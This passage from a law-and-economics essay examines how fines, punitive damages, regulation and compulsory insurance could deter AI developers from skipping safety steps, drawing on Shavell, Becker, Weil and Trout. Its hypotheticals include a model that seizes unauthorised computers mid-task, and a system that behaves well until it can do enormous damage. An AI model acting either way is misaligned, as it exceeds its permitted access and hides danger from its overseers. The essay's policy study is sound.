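An act-based sanction also exposes people to less risk. An owner that gains $1.5 million from its tank should keep it, but if the owner is risk-averse, it might give up the tank to avoid a 10% chance of a $10 million fine for a spill. A certain fine of $1 million for keeping the tank would still leave the owner $500,000 better off with it, so the owner would keep it.

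Shavell shows that when parties are risk-averse, the best harm-based fine may be lower than the harm, partly because a higher fine would discourage more useful acts. The argument is weaker if they can buy insurance, which replaces the risk of a fine with a fixed premium. If a harm-based fine is too small because a party has few assets to pay it, risk aversion adds a little deterrence, since the party fears losing everything more than a risk-neutral one would.

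The state may also know more than the party about a risk, especially when research is expensive. Van den Bergh and Visscher note that a government can investigate dangers that individual firms could not afford to study. Suppose it would cost $5 million to find out what makes some of the 1,000 chemical tanks more likely to rupture. No owner would pay that much to learn about its own tank, but the state would spend only $5,000 per tank. Publishing the findings would not change the behaviour of owners who ignored them or who had too little money for liability to deter them, but a fine for using the more dangerous tanks would affect at least those owners who could pay it.

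### Attempted crimes

Punishing attempted crimes is an existing form of act-based sanction. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, treats any potentially harmful activity as an attempt. On that definition, skipping the safety step would count as an attempt.

He argues that punishing attempts raises the chance of punishment and costs less than catching more of the people who do harm. Suppose that a gunman has a 30% chance of hitting the victim, that the police catch half of all gunmen and that the longest possible sentence is ten years. Suppose also that the gunman will shoot unless the expected sentence is more than two years. If the law punishes only those who hit, the gunman faces a 15% chance of ten years in prison, an expected sentence of 1.5 years, and shoots. If it also punishes those who miss, the expected sentence rises to five years and the gunman does not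 shoot. To deter the gunman without punishing attempts, the police would have to catch more than two thirds of those who hit.

The calculation for prison is the same as for limited assets, except that the maximum sentence replaces the money a party can lose. It applies to many ordinary crimes because offenders such as car thieves tend to have little money and often escape punishment.

Criminal law usually punishes an attempt less than a completed crime. Shavell's 1985 article, *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, finds that the case for punishing attempts does not in itself justify this discount. His 1990 article concludes that a court with full information about the act could impose the same sanction whether or not harm followed. A court with less information has to estimate how likely the attempt was to succeed. Shavell also discusses incentives to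 change course during an attempt. These may justify some discount, because a gunman who has missed once has little reason not to fire again if missing carries the same sentence as killing.

*Impossibility, Subjective Probability, and Punishment for Attempts* (Friedman, 1991) considers attempts that could never have succeeded, such as putting sugar in a rival's tea in the belief that it is poison. The expected harm, and so the right fine, is zero if measured by what could actually have happened, but the poisoner chose to act believing the powder was deadly. Excusing such people would weaken the threat of punishment for everyone planning a poisoning, since none of them expects to have picked up sugar by mistake.

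A developer might raise the same defence. After skipping its safety step, it could study the released model for a year and show that it could never have caused a catastrophe. If the law accepted that defence, only companies whose models were dangerous would pay, and the threat would shrink towards that of a harm-based penalty. The fine should depend on the risk as the company could have judged it when it skipped the step.

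Shavell notes that someone caught at a very early stage of an attempted crime, or carrying only a pocket knife, may well face no sanction. The expected harm is small, and the state cannot easily tell who was dangerous. This suggests penalising AI developers for clear decisions that could soon lead to harm, such as releasing an untested model, before trying to judge their early design choices.

### Damages for exposure to a risk

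Private law can penalise acts too, if it lets people claim damages for being exposed to a risk. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 neighbours to a chemical, giving each a 10% chance of an illness that will appear in twenty years and cost $1 million. If victims must wait until they are ill, about 100 will sue for a total of $100 million, but by then the factory's owner may no longer exist. If they can sue for exposure, each of the 1,000 can claim $100,000 immediately. The total is still $100 million, but the owner has to pay while it has the money.

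Exposure claims compensate people badly. The 900 who stay healthy each receive $100,000 they turn out not to need, while the 100 who fall ill are each $900,000 short. Exposure claims also require ten times as many lawsuits as claims for illness. If the owner has only $60 million, the first 600 people to win take all of it, so everyone has a reason to sue quickly, before doctors know how dangerous the exposure was.

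In the factory case, suing early changes when the owner pays but not how much, because the illnesses strike people independently and about 100 will occur in any case. For a single catastrophe that harms everyone or no one, suing early also changes the amount. The developer in the example would owe $1 trillion if the catastrophe happened, but only $1 billion for exposing people to the risk. Limited assets are therefore a much stronger reason to charge for the risk of a catastrophe than for the risk of many separate illnesses.

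Private claims would be a poor way to collect that $1 billion. In a country of 330 million people, it comes to about $3 each, and nobody would go to court for $3. Van den Bergh and Visscher call this "rational apathy". A group claim might help, but a public authority could impose a single fine without having to find and pay so many people.

### When limited assets lead to too much care

Economists disagree about whether judgment-proof parties take too little care. Shavell's model assumes that care takes effort, not money. He notes that if care costs money, spending on it also leaves less for victims to collect. Later work on how possible insolvency affects care includes Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) and Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (2006).

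Suppose a firm with $9 million has a 50% chance of causing $10 million of harm. It could cut the chance to 20% by spending $3.2 million. This would reduce the expected harm by $3 million, so the precaution costs more than it is worth. Without the precaution, the firm has a 50% chance of keeping $9 million, or $4.5 million on average. With it, the firm has an 80% chance of keeping $5.8 million, or $4.64 million on average. The firm buys the precaution because, if the accident happens anyway, the money it spent would otherwise have gone to the victims.

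*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than a fault-based rule, the opposite of Shavell's result.

This effect is strong only when an accident is likely, because a firm saves money at the victims' expense only if the accident happens. The example developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, so each dollar it spends on safety costs it about 99.9 cents. This small saving still leaves it with far too little reason to take the safety step.

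An owner's incentive to take a precaution also depends on whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. If an owner with $3 million has a tank with a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm, halving that chance would reduce the owner's expected loss by $150,000, compared with a $500,000 benefit to society. The wall described earlier, which would limit the harm to $4 million, would be worth nothing to this owner, who would lose the full $3 million with or without it if the harm occurred.

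The example developer has the same problem. It would gain nothing from a measure that reduced the harm from a catastrophe from $1 trillion to $200 billion. Judgment-proof parties may therefore neglect containing accidents even more than preventing them. A fine for skipping a safety test would not correct this, so the law would have to penalise the lack of a containment plan as well.

### What a developer already stands to lose

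A company has reasons to avoid a catastrophe even if it will never have to pay for one. Customers would leave, governments might close it down, and its staff and their families could be among the victims. Shavell accepts that moral feeling and the prospect of losing their reputation also restrain people, and that the stronger these restraints are, the less the law is needed.

For a valuable company, this could be enough. Suppose the owners of the example developer expect large future profits and would lose $400 billion if a catastrophe destroyed the business, more than the $100 billion a court could collect. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that loss costs them $400 million on average, so they would take the safety step. But they would still skip any step that cost between $400 million and $1 billion, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

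If anything, this weakens the case for relying on liability. If a catastrophe would wipe out the owners anyway, a court that took the company's remaining assets would take little they could otherwise have kept. The damages would help victims but add almost nothing to the owners' incentive to take precautions. A fine for skipping the safety step would strengthen that incentive, because the company would have to pay even if no catastrophe happened.

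The fear of losing the business is also weaker when the business is doing badly. A developer that expects to fail unless it soon releases a model has few future profits to protect, and skipping the safety step may be its best chance of survival. It may also have too little money to pay a large fine, in which case a regulator would have to block the release instead of relying on a fine.

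## The case for larger penalties when harm or a near miss does occur

An act-based fine works only if someone checks what people do, and checking is expensive. The state could avoid most of that expense by checking rarely and imposing very heavy penalties for the few violations it finds. Economists have argued about how far to take this idea since Becker's essay. A related proposal would make AI companies pay very large sums after a small accident that could have been a catastrophe.

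### High fines and little monitoring

In the textbook case, an act does $1,000 of harm, the authority catches one violator in four, and the fine is $4,000. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the authority could instead catch one in ten and charge $10,000. The expected fine is still $1,000, so the same people commit the act, but it spends much less on catching them. It could save even more by catching one in a hundred and charging $100,000.

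Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the state should reduce the probability of detection as close to zero as it can and raise the fine to match. A government that hires fewer police and lengthens sentences saves money without any obvious increase in crime. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a small chance of capture.

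Becker himself doubted that offenders were risk-neutral. Experienced judges often said that a higher chance of conviction deters people more than a heavier sentence, and the studies of serious crime that he cited mostly supported this view. In his model, people who respond this way like risk, so a small chance of a severe penalty deters them less than a large chance of a mild one. If offenders like risk, the state does better with a moderate chance of conviction and a moderate punishment.

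### Why the largest fine is seldom the best

A fine is limited by what the violator owns. If violators in the textbook case have $20,000 each, the authority has to catch about one in twenty to keep the expected fine at $1,000. Polinsky and Shavell show that it should catch slightly fewer. When the expected fine falls just below $1,000, the additional people who commit the violation gain almost as much as the harm they do. Society loses very little by letting them act, and it saves on enforcement.

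Prison can add deterrence when a fine cannot be raised any further. But it is expensive and, unlike a fine, raises no money, so Polinsky and Shavell recommend using the largest possible fine before any prison term. They also see a use for imprisoning employees of firms that could afford the fine, because an employer can threaten its staff only with dismissal or lower pay, which may not be enough to stop them from, for instance, rigging bids.

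Polinsky and Shavell (1979) first proved, in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, that risk aversion is another reason to stop short of the maximum fine. Suppose each violator has $10,000, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of their wealth. A certain fine of $1,900 lowers the square root from 100 to 90. A 10% chance of losing all $10,000 lowers it by the same amount on average, so both penalties deter equally. But the state collects $1,900 per violator from the certain fine and an average of only $1,000 from the uncertain one. Taxpayers have to make up the $900 difference, and the violators are no better off. The rarer, heavier fine is therefore worth using only if it saves more than $900 per violator in enforcement.

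This drawback arises only if people pay the fine. Under a fault-based rule that everyone obeys, nobody pays, so the largest fine is again best, provided that courts make no mistakes.

Mistakes weaken deterrence in both directions. Letting off the guilty makes a violation cheaper, and penalising the innocent makes compliance less worthwhile. If a court wrongly clears a share *a* of the violators brought before it and wrongly penalises a share *b* of the innocent, a party commits the act when

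*g* > (1 − *a* − *b*) × *pf*.

With 10% errors of each kind, the $4,000 fine in the textbook case deters people whose gain is up to $800 instead of $1,000. Raising the fine to $5,000 would restore full deterrence, but a law-abiding person would have a 2.5% chance of paying it. If the authority then caught a tenth as many people and charged ten times as much, the average cost to an innocent person would stay at $125, but that person would face a 0.25% chance of a $50,000 fine. Law-abiding people usually far outnumber violators, so Polinsky and Shavell conclude that sparing them this risk can justify a much lower fine. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, adds that convicting innocent people makes the public lose confidence in enforcement.

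Stigler also argued that penalties must leave offenders a reason not to do something worse, a principle economists call *marginal deterrence*. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5, he wrote, might as well take $5,000. If a polluter's expected fine is $100 for dumping one gallon and $500 for dumping five, it has a reason to dump less. If an AI developer stood to lose the whole company for skipping one test, then once it had skipped one, it would have no legal reason to carry out the others.

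A further difficulty arises when the same inspection uncovers many kinds of violation. Suppose inspectors visit one chemical plant in five and the owner of each plant has $10 million. A violation with an expected harm of $100,000 calls for a $500,000 fine, and one with an expected harm of $2 million calls for the full $10 million. If the inspectors visited only one plant in fifty, the state could raise the smaller fine to $5 million and deter the lesser violation just as effectively. It could not raise the larger fine, so the expected penalty for the worse violation would drop from $2 million to $200,000.

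Existing fines may still be too low. Polinsky and Shavell observed in 2005 that companies' fines for breaking health and safety rules were often tiny compared with their assets. They cited an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm, though the estimate excluded restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. They thought the state could easily double many fines and spend less on enforcement. Risk aversion is also a weaker argument against heavy fines for large AI developers than for most offenders.

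### Punitive damages for injurers who might escape

Courts can apply the same logic in private lawsuits through punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should be the harm divided by the probability of being held liable. If courts can trace only one in four of the chemical spills described earlier, a firm held liable should pay $10 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages.

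American courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Calandrillo (2012) instead defends the economists' rule, which bases them on how likely the firm was to escape liability. A firm that was likely to escape should pay punitive damages even if it did nothing outrageous, while one that was certain to be caught should pay none.

The rule would add little to the bill for a well-publicised AI accident, because the developer would have had little chance of escaping.

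### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would use punitive damages for a different purpose. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, which he calls *uninsurable risks*. In an essay for Noema magazine, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

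One of the two main parts of Weil's proposal is strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American law makes people pay for the harm these activities cause even if they took reasonable precautions, because the activities are uncommon and put others at serious risk even when done carefully. Anthropic's proposal for SB 1047, by contrast, would have excused a developer that had taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer also pays for harm that occurs despite every reasonable precaution, and a victim does not have to prove which precaution the developer should have taken, which would be hard while experts disagree about what works.

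The other part is a form of punitive damages meant to "pull forward" the liability that courts could never collect after a catastrophe. A court would award them when an AI system caused a modest harm that the developer could pay for, if the harm was linked to an uninsurable risk. Suppose a model doing a routine task takes over computers it has no permission to use and does $10 million of damage before engineers shut it down. The damage might have been far greater if the model had been more capable or the engineers slower. The computers' owners would sue for their $10 million, and the court would add a sum for the catastrophe that could have happened. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, the aim is to make the amount developers expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

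Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance. The announcement of his talk at Harvard College (2026) describes requirements that grow with the dangerous capabilities of a developer's models.

### Undetected harm and uncollectable harm

Weil's punitive damages resemble Becker's multiplier, which corrects for harm that nobody traced. But Weil's damages are for a harm that has not happened and that the company could not pay for if it did, so they would be necessary even if courts traced every accident to the company responsible.

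The two rules therefore differ sharply on a near miss that everybody knows about. Polinsky and Shavell's rule would add no punitive damages, because the developer could not have escaped liability, while Weil's might add billions. Both rules are meant to make the average payment equal the average harm, but only Weil's includes the part of the harm that exceeds the developer's assets.

They also require different information. To apply Becker's multiplier, a court has to estimate how often injurers escape liability. Weil's rule requires estimates of how likely a catastrophe was, how large it would have been, how much of it the company could have paid for and how likely a near miss was. Weil's punitive damages therefore give up one attraction of strict liability for harm, which is that a court can simply measure the harm and charge for it. They work like a fine for the risky act, with the near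 miss as the means of detecting it.

### The award in the example developer's case

If the example developer caused a $1 trillion catastrophe, it could pay only $100 billion, leaving $900 billion that nobody could collect. Skipping the safety step carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of this, so the uncollectable expected harm is

0.001 × ($1 trillion − $100 billion) = $900 million.

Suppose skipping the step also carries a 2% chance of a near miss that causes $10 million of harm. For punitive damages to average $900 million, the award after a near miss has to be $900 million divided by 0.02, or $45 billion, which is 4,500 times the harm.

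The developer would then expect to pay $900 million in punitive damages, $100 million for the catastrophe and $200,000 in compensation for the near miss. The total, slightly over $1 billion, exceeds the $300 million the developer would gain by skipping the safety step, so it would take the step.

The award depends heavily on how likely the near miss was:

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive award needed | Multiple of the $10 million harm |
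|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 billion | 900 |
| 2% | $45 billion | 4,500 |
| 0.9% | $100 billion | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | $180 billion | 18,000 |

Below 0.9%, the award exceeds everything the company owns, so the method can no longer make it face the full expected harm. At 0.5%, the company's expected loss would be up to $500 million from a near miss and $100 million from a catastrophe. That would still stop it from skipping a step that costs $300 million, but not one that costs $700 million. Below 0.2%, it would skip even the $300 million step.

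Both corrections would apply to a company that could conceal half of its near misses. The award would double to $90 billion, and the method would start to fail at a near-miss probability of 1.8% instead of 0.9%. Compulsory insurance would let the method work at lower probabilities. If the developer had $50 billion of cover that also paid punitive awards, the uncollectable expected harm would fall to $850 million and the most a court could collect would rise to $150 billion. The method would then work down to a probability of about 0.6%, if the insurer's premiums reflected the risk.

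### Constitutional limits on the ratio

American courts could not award 4,500 times the harm under current law. The Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. In BMW v. Gore (1996), it struck down an award and gave lower courts three guideposts for judging others, but set no fixed maximum. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), it overturned a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation, and added that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional.

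If punitive damages were limited to nine times the harm, the example developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages for a $10 million near miss. At a 2% chance, that adds only $1.8 million to its expected costs. It would expect to pay about $102 million in total, so it would skip the step to gain $300 million. The near miss would have to do $5 billion of damage for the limit to reach $45 billion.

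Calandrillo calls the ceiling on punitive damages of about ten times compensation arbitrary and wants courts to abolish it. The ceiling conflicts with Becker's rule, under which a firm with a 2% chance of being caught should pay 50 times the harm. The Court went further in Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker, limiting punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of compensation. It chose this limit based on the median ratio of punitive damages to compensation in samples of past verdicts. *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, a critique of the ruling, finds no sound scientific basis for treating that ratio as an upper limit.

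Courts also have reason to be cautious. An article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, objects that deterrence theory requires jurors to estimate largely speculative probabilities, and that expert economists disagree with one another. Estimating a firm's chance of escaping blame for a chemical spill is already hard, and estimating the chance that a $10 million software accident could have become a $1 trillion catastrophe is much harder.

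Weil accepts that the law would have to change. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he names the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main shortcomings of current law. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, considers this a serious obstacle. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and Trout thinks doing so would require a major change in doctrine that would affect all of tort law. A legislature could authorise larger awards, but it could not exempt them from constitutional review.

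### Dangers that give no warning

Even without a legal ceiling, the method works only if near misses occur. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that it would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce "warning shots". If the probability of a near miss is close to zero, no award is large enough to deter the developer, who would then face only liability for the harm itself, which it could not pay in full. An AI system might pose such a risk if it behaved well until it was capable of doing enormous damage.

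Near misses must also harm someone who can sue. Weil doubts that liability can reach some of the ways a developer might add to the danger. For example, if a leading company published details of its training methods, its rivals might catch up and the whole industry might become less careful, but nobody could sensibly sue the company for the consequences.

A foreign developer may also have few assets in the country where it does harm. It would then be judgment-proof there, however rich it was at home, and larger awards would make no difference. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. Despite these limits, he regards liability as the centrepiece of AI governance, a view that other scholars dispute.

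### Preventing near misses without preventing the catastrophe

Large awards for near misses give companies a reason to prevent near misses, but doing so may not make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the example developer could spend $50 million on software that stopped 90% of small incidents but left the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. Its expected punitive damages would fall from $900 million to $90 million. Skipping the safety step would then have an expected cost of $240 million: $90 million in punitive damages, $50 million for the software and $100 million in expected losses from a catastrophe. The safety step costs $300 million, so the company would buy the software and skip the step. The public would face the same danger as before, with fewer small incidents to warn of it.

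Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to reduce the smaller harm also reduces the uninsurable risk. The formula would give heavy weight to the *elasticity* between the two, roughly the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when a company reduces the smaller harm by 1%.

Under Weil's reply, the court would award no punitive damages for the incidents in the software example, because the elasticity is zero. The company would no longer have a reason to buy the software, but it would have no reason to take the safety step either. To encourage such steps, courts would have to find other incidents that companies could prevent only by making a catastrophe less likely, which Trout expects to be difficult.

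A company might also hide its near misses. Polinsky and Shavell note that high sanctions can lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. A developer facing a $45 billion award over $10 million of damage could afford to pay the victims many times their losses to settle quietly.

### Whether courts could set the awards

Trout predicts that courts' estimates would be ad hoc, vary widely and miss much of the available information. Variation alone need not weaken deterrence. If half of juries would award $30 billion and the other half $60 billion, a risk-neutral developer would respond as if the award were certain to be $45 billion.

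Larger disagreements among juries weaken deterrence because the developer cannot pay the highest awards in full. Suppose nine juries in ten put the probability of a catastrophe at zero and the tenth put it at 1 in 100. Their average estimate would be correct, at 1 in 1,000. But the tenth jury would award $450 billion, of which the developer could pay only $100 billion. The developer's expected punitive damages would therefore be $200 million instead of $900 million.

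Trout's more serious objection is that developers would learn little about what to fix. If awards did not reflect how careful a company had been, spending more on safety would reduce what it owed only by preventing near misses. Trout suspects companies would consider good lawyers a safer investment. Lawyers who could cut the expected awards by 90% for $50 million would have the same effect as the software in the earlier example.

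### An alternative to waiting for near misses

Trout proposes that the government promise to cover the damages from an AI disaster, and that any developer using more than a set amount of computing power pay a fee before each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey.

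The survey would encourage honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their own fees. Trout's remedies include making the rewards much larger and ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee.

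Instead of the $45 billion award, the example developer would pay an extra fee of $900 million for skipping the safety step. Like an act-based sanction, the fee would be small enough for the company to pay and would not depend on a near miss.

The fee would work only if it depended on how careful the developer was. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover. Regulators set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an owner could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. That fee would have the same weakness unless the survey also separated careful developers from careless ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that poorly designed government cover for AI catastrophes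 could make companies less careful, because someone else would pay for the damage.

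## The case for using both together

Each kind of sanction can work where the other fails. A fire code can make a restaurant install sprinklers even if it could not pay damages after a fire, and the threat of a lawsuit can make a richer restaurant clear oily rags out of its storage closet. Shavell, who gives this example, thinks it explains why companies that obey safety regulations can generally still be sued.

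### Two chemical tanks

Suppose two firms each use the substandard tank from the earlier examples, where $200,000 of maintenance cuts the chance of a rupture from 10% to 6%. A lining costs another $500,000 and cuts the chance further, to 2%. A rupture would do $10 million of harm at the first firm, which has only $2 million in assets, and $30 million at the second, which has $50 million in assets. The harm depends on which chemicals are in the tank that week, so the regulator cannot tell which firm is more dangerous.

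At the first firm, each precaution reduces expected harm by $400,000, so maintenance is worth its cost and the lining is not. At the second firm, each reduces it by $1.2 million, so both are worth their cost.

| Policy | Firm with $2 million | Firm with $50 million | Precautions plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Takes no precautions | Maintenance and lining | $2.3 million |
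| A rule requiring both precautions | Maintenance and lining | Maintenance and lining | $2.2 million |
| A rule requiring maintenance, plus liability | Maintenance | Maintenance and lining | $2.1 million |

The combination gives the best possible result. Without liability, the regulator has to require the lining at both tanks, because requiring only maintenance would raise the total to $2.8 million. With liability, it can leave the lining out of the rule, since the firm that needs one will install it anyway.

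The result depends on how much the firms own. If the first firm had $10 million, it would maintain its tank without being told to, and liability alone would be enough. If the second firm had only $2 million, liability would not lead either firm to take precautions. The regulator should then require both precautions, and adding liability would make no difference.

### Shavell's model

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, works out the general case. Each party chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and spending more lowers the probability of harm, *q*. Parties differ in how much harm they would do, and only the party itself knows its own *h*. A party that is liable for harm chooses *x* to minimise

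*x* + *q*(*x*) × *p* × min(*h*, *w*)

where *p* is the chance that it has to face a lawsuit and min(*h*, *w*) is the smaller of the harm and its assets. Society wants it to minimise *x* + *q*(*x*)*h*. The party therefore takes care as if it could do only *p* × min(*h*, *w*) of harm. Someone who could do $100,000 of harm, owns $60,000 and has a 50% chance of being sued will be as careful as if the harm were $30,000.

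A regulator that cannot observe *h* has to set one standard for everybody. Under regulation alone, the best standard is the level of care that suits a party of average dangerousness. If parties are also liable, each takes the care that the standard requires or the care that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The best standard is then usually lower. Lowering it saves the least dangerous parties money, while liability keeps the more dangerous ones from cutting back as far. The regulator only has to consider the parties that would do no more than the minimum.

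A working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives an example in which parties would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each of them to spend $86.12 on care. Adding liability changes it as follows:

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard | Who does no more than the standard |
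|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Parties that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Parties that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Everyone |

For the parties with $80,000 or $70,000, liability alone works better than regulation alone, and using both is better still. For those with $60,000, liability would lead even the most dangerous to spend only about $80, so it adds nothing to a standard of $86.12.

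Shavell also considers a case where part of the harm is the same for everyone and the regulator knows its size better than the parties do. Parties with $80,000 expect this part to be about $10,000. If the regulator knows that it is $20,000, the best standard rises from $70 to $81. If the regulator knows that it is zero, there should be no standard, because the parties are already too careful. A minimum standard can therefore correct for optimism as well as for a lack of money, provided the regulator's estimate is better than the parties'.

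### Equal wealth, unpredictable courts and the cost of inspection

In Shavell's example, everyone in a row of the table has the same assets. Combining the two methods helps there because some victims never sue, which makes even the least dangerous parties too careless. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages, as Becker's rule recommends. Schmitz (2000) finds in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that when courts do this, joint use helps only if wealth differs between parties.

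To see why, suppose that everyone has $60,000 and that courts fully correct for harms that never lead to a lawsuit. Under liability alone, parties that would do less than $60,000 of harm take the right amount of care. Those that would do more take only as much care as would be right for $60,000 of harm. A standard below that level would only make the less dangerous parties spend too much on care. A standard above it would determine how much care everyone takes, so liability would have no effect. The state should therefore use one method or the other in this case. But if some parties are much poorer than the rest, as in the example of the two tanks, a low standard can improve their behaviour without affecting richer firms.

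Fault-based liability can also fail because people cannot be sure what a court will count as careful. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that a minimum standard can correct some of the resulting mistakes. Suppose that the first tank's owner could pay the full $10 million, and that after a rupture a court would find the owner at fault 30% of the time without maintenance and 25% of the time with it. Maintenance would reduce the owner's expected damages from $300,000 to $150,000. This saving is less than the $200,000 cost of maintenance, so the owner would skip a worthwhile precaution unless a rule required it.

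Uncertainty can also make firms too careful. If courts would blame the owner of a maintained tank 90% of the time, but never if the owner had added a lining, the owner would spend $500,000 on the lining to avoid $540,000 in expected damages. But the lining reduces the expected harm by only $400,000. A minimum standard cannot correct this, because it does not stop firms from doing more than it requires.

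Adding regulation to liability also means paying for inspections. In the two-tank example, adding the maintenance rule saves $200,000, so the rule is not worth having if checking each tank costs more than $100,000. Lawsuits can cost far less. On Shavell's figures, if accidents happen 0.03% of the time and each costs $200 to settle or try, the average cost is 6 cents per party, which few inspections could match. Random checks would narrow the gap. Innes (2004), in *Enforcement Costs, Optimal Sanctions, and the Choice between Ex Post Liability and Ex Ante Regulation*, analyses a case in which the authority rarely discovers accidents but always penalises careless conduct. In that case, waiting for harm is much less attractive, even if it costs very little.

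For AI developers, the best combination of liability and rules depends on the size of the harm. The example developer could pay for a $5 billion accident, so liability can provide most of the deterrence. For the $1 trillion catastrophe, most of the deterrence has to come from a rule.

Combining the two can also make a party pay twice. If the state charged $1 million for using a substandard tank and another $10 million after a spill, an owner that could pay would expect to lose $2 million for creating $1 million of expected harm. It would give up the tank even if it gained $1.5 million from using it. Shavell's model avoids this because a party that meets the standard pays no fine. A strict charge would have to be reduced by the damages the party already expects to pay. The example developer's charge would fall from $1 billion to $900 million.

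### Insurance as a charge on conduct

Compulsory insurance combines the two methods differently. Liability arises only after harm, but the policyholder pays the premium beforehand. Because the premium can depend on how careful the policyholder is, it works like a charge on conduct.

Suppose the law made the first tank's owner, who has $2 million, insure against the full $10 million of harm. At a fair price, the premium would be $1 million without maintenance and $600,000 with it. Maintenance costs $200,000 and would cut the premium by $400,000, so the owner would maintain the tank. The lining would cut the premium by another $400,000 but cost $500,000, so the owner would not install it. The owner would make the right decision about both precautions without an official having to judge either.

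This fails if the insurer cannot tell whether the owner maintains the tank. The premium would be $1 million either way, and the owner would no longer stand to lose even its own $2 million in a rupture, so it would have less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. The insurer could send an inspector, but only an inspection costing less than $200,000, the owner's net gain from maintenance, would be worthwhile.

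*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that AI law borrow from the American law on nuclear accidents. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for them, which would reduce litigation and limit the total that insurers might owe. The law would also cap the developer's liability and require insurance up to the cap. A cap need not weaken deterrence, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. If the cap is well above those assets, compulsory insurance puts more money at stake than unlimited liability without insurance.

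A cap much above $200 billion would make the example developer more careful, although Trout doubts that it would have this effect on developers. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $200 billion claim adds $200 million to a fair premium, but the developer gains $300 million by skipping its safety step. To deter this, the cap would have to exceed $300 billion, or the insurer would have to charge at least 50% more than the expected loss. Insurers do tend to charge extra when a risk is very uncertain.

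Insurance could also help with developers that are too optimistic. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, since they hold back least. A developer that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would expect a $200 billion liability to cost it an average of $20 million. If its insurer put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the developer would face the $200 million premium despite its own lower estimate.

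Trout accepts that premiums alone will not produce the right amount of care, because monitoring is expensive and rare disasters leave little data for setting prices. But insurers can also inspect their customers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Competition normally discourages these efforts, since a rival can copy the research or attract customers who dislike inspections. In the nuclear industry, insurers pooled their money to cover large risks, and one pool, American Nuclear Insurers, has a monopoly on insuring plants against claims by the public. Its engineers regularly inspect the plants and share their recommendations with the owners.

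The plants' owners also have a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that conducts its own inspections. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout thinks that AI insurers would have similar reasons to supervise developers, and that they might currently do it better than public agencies. He does not expect insurers to replace regulation, and the threat of government action was one reason the nuclear industry supervised itself well.

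The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weakest on what an insurer can observe. A nuclear engineer can inspect a reactor and work out how it might fail, but it is less clear what an inspector should look for in an AI model. Some large insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from the liability policies they sell to companies.

### Testing combined with liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) also models the decision to release an AI system when its dangers are unknown. A developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm, and more novel algorithms carry more uncertain harms. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone immediately or first try it on a small group to learn how much harm a full release would do.

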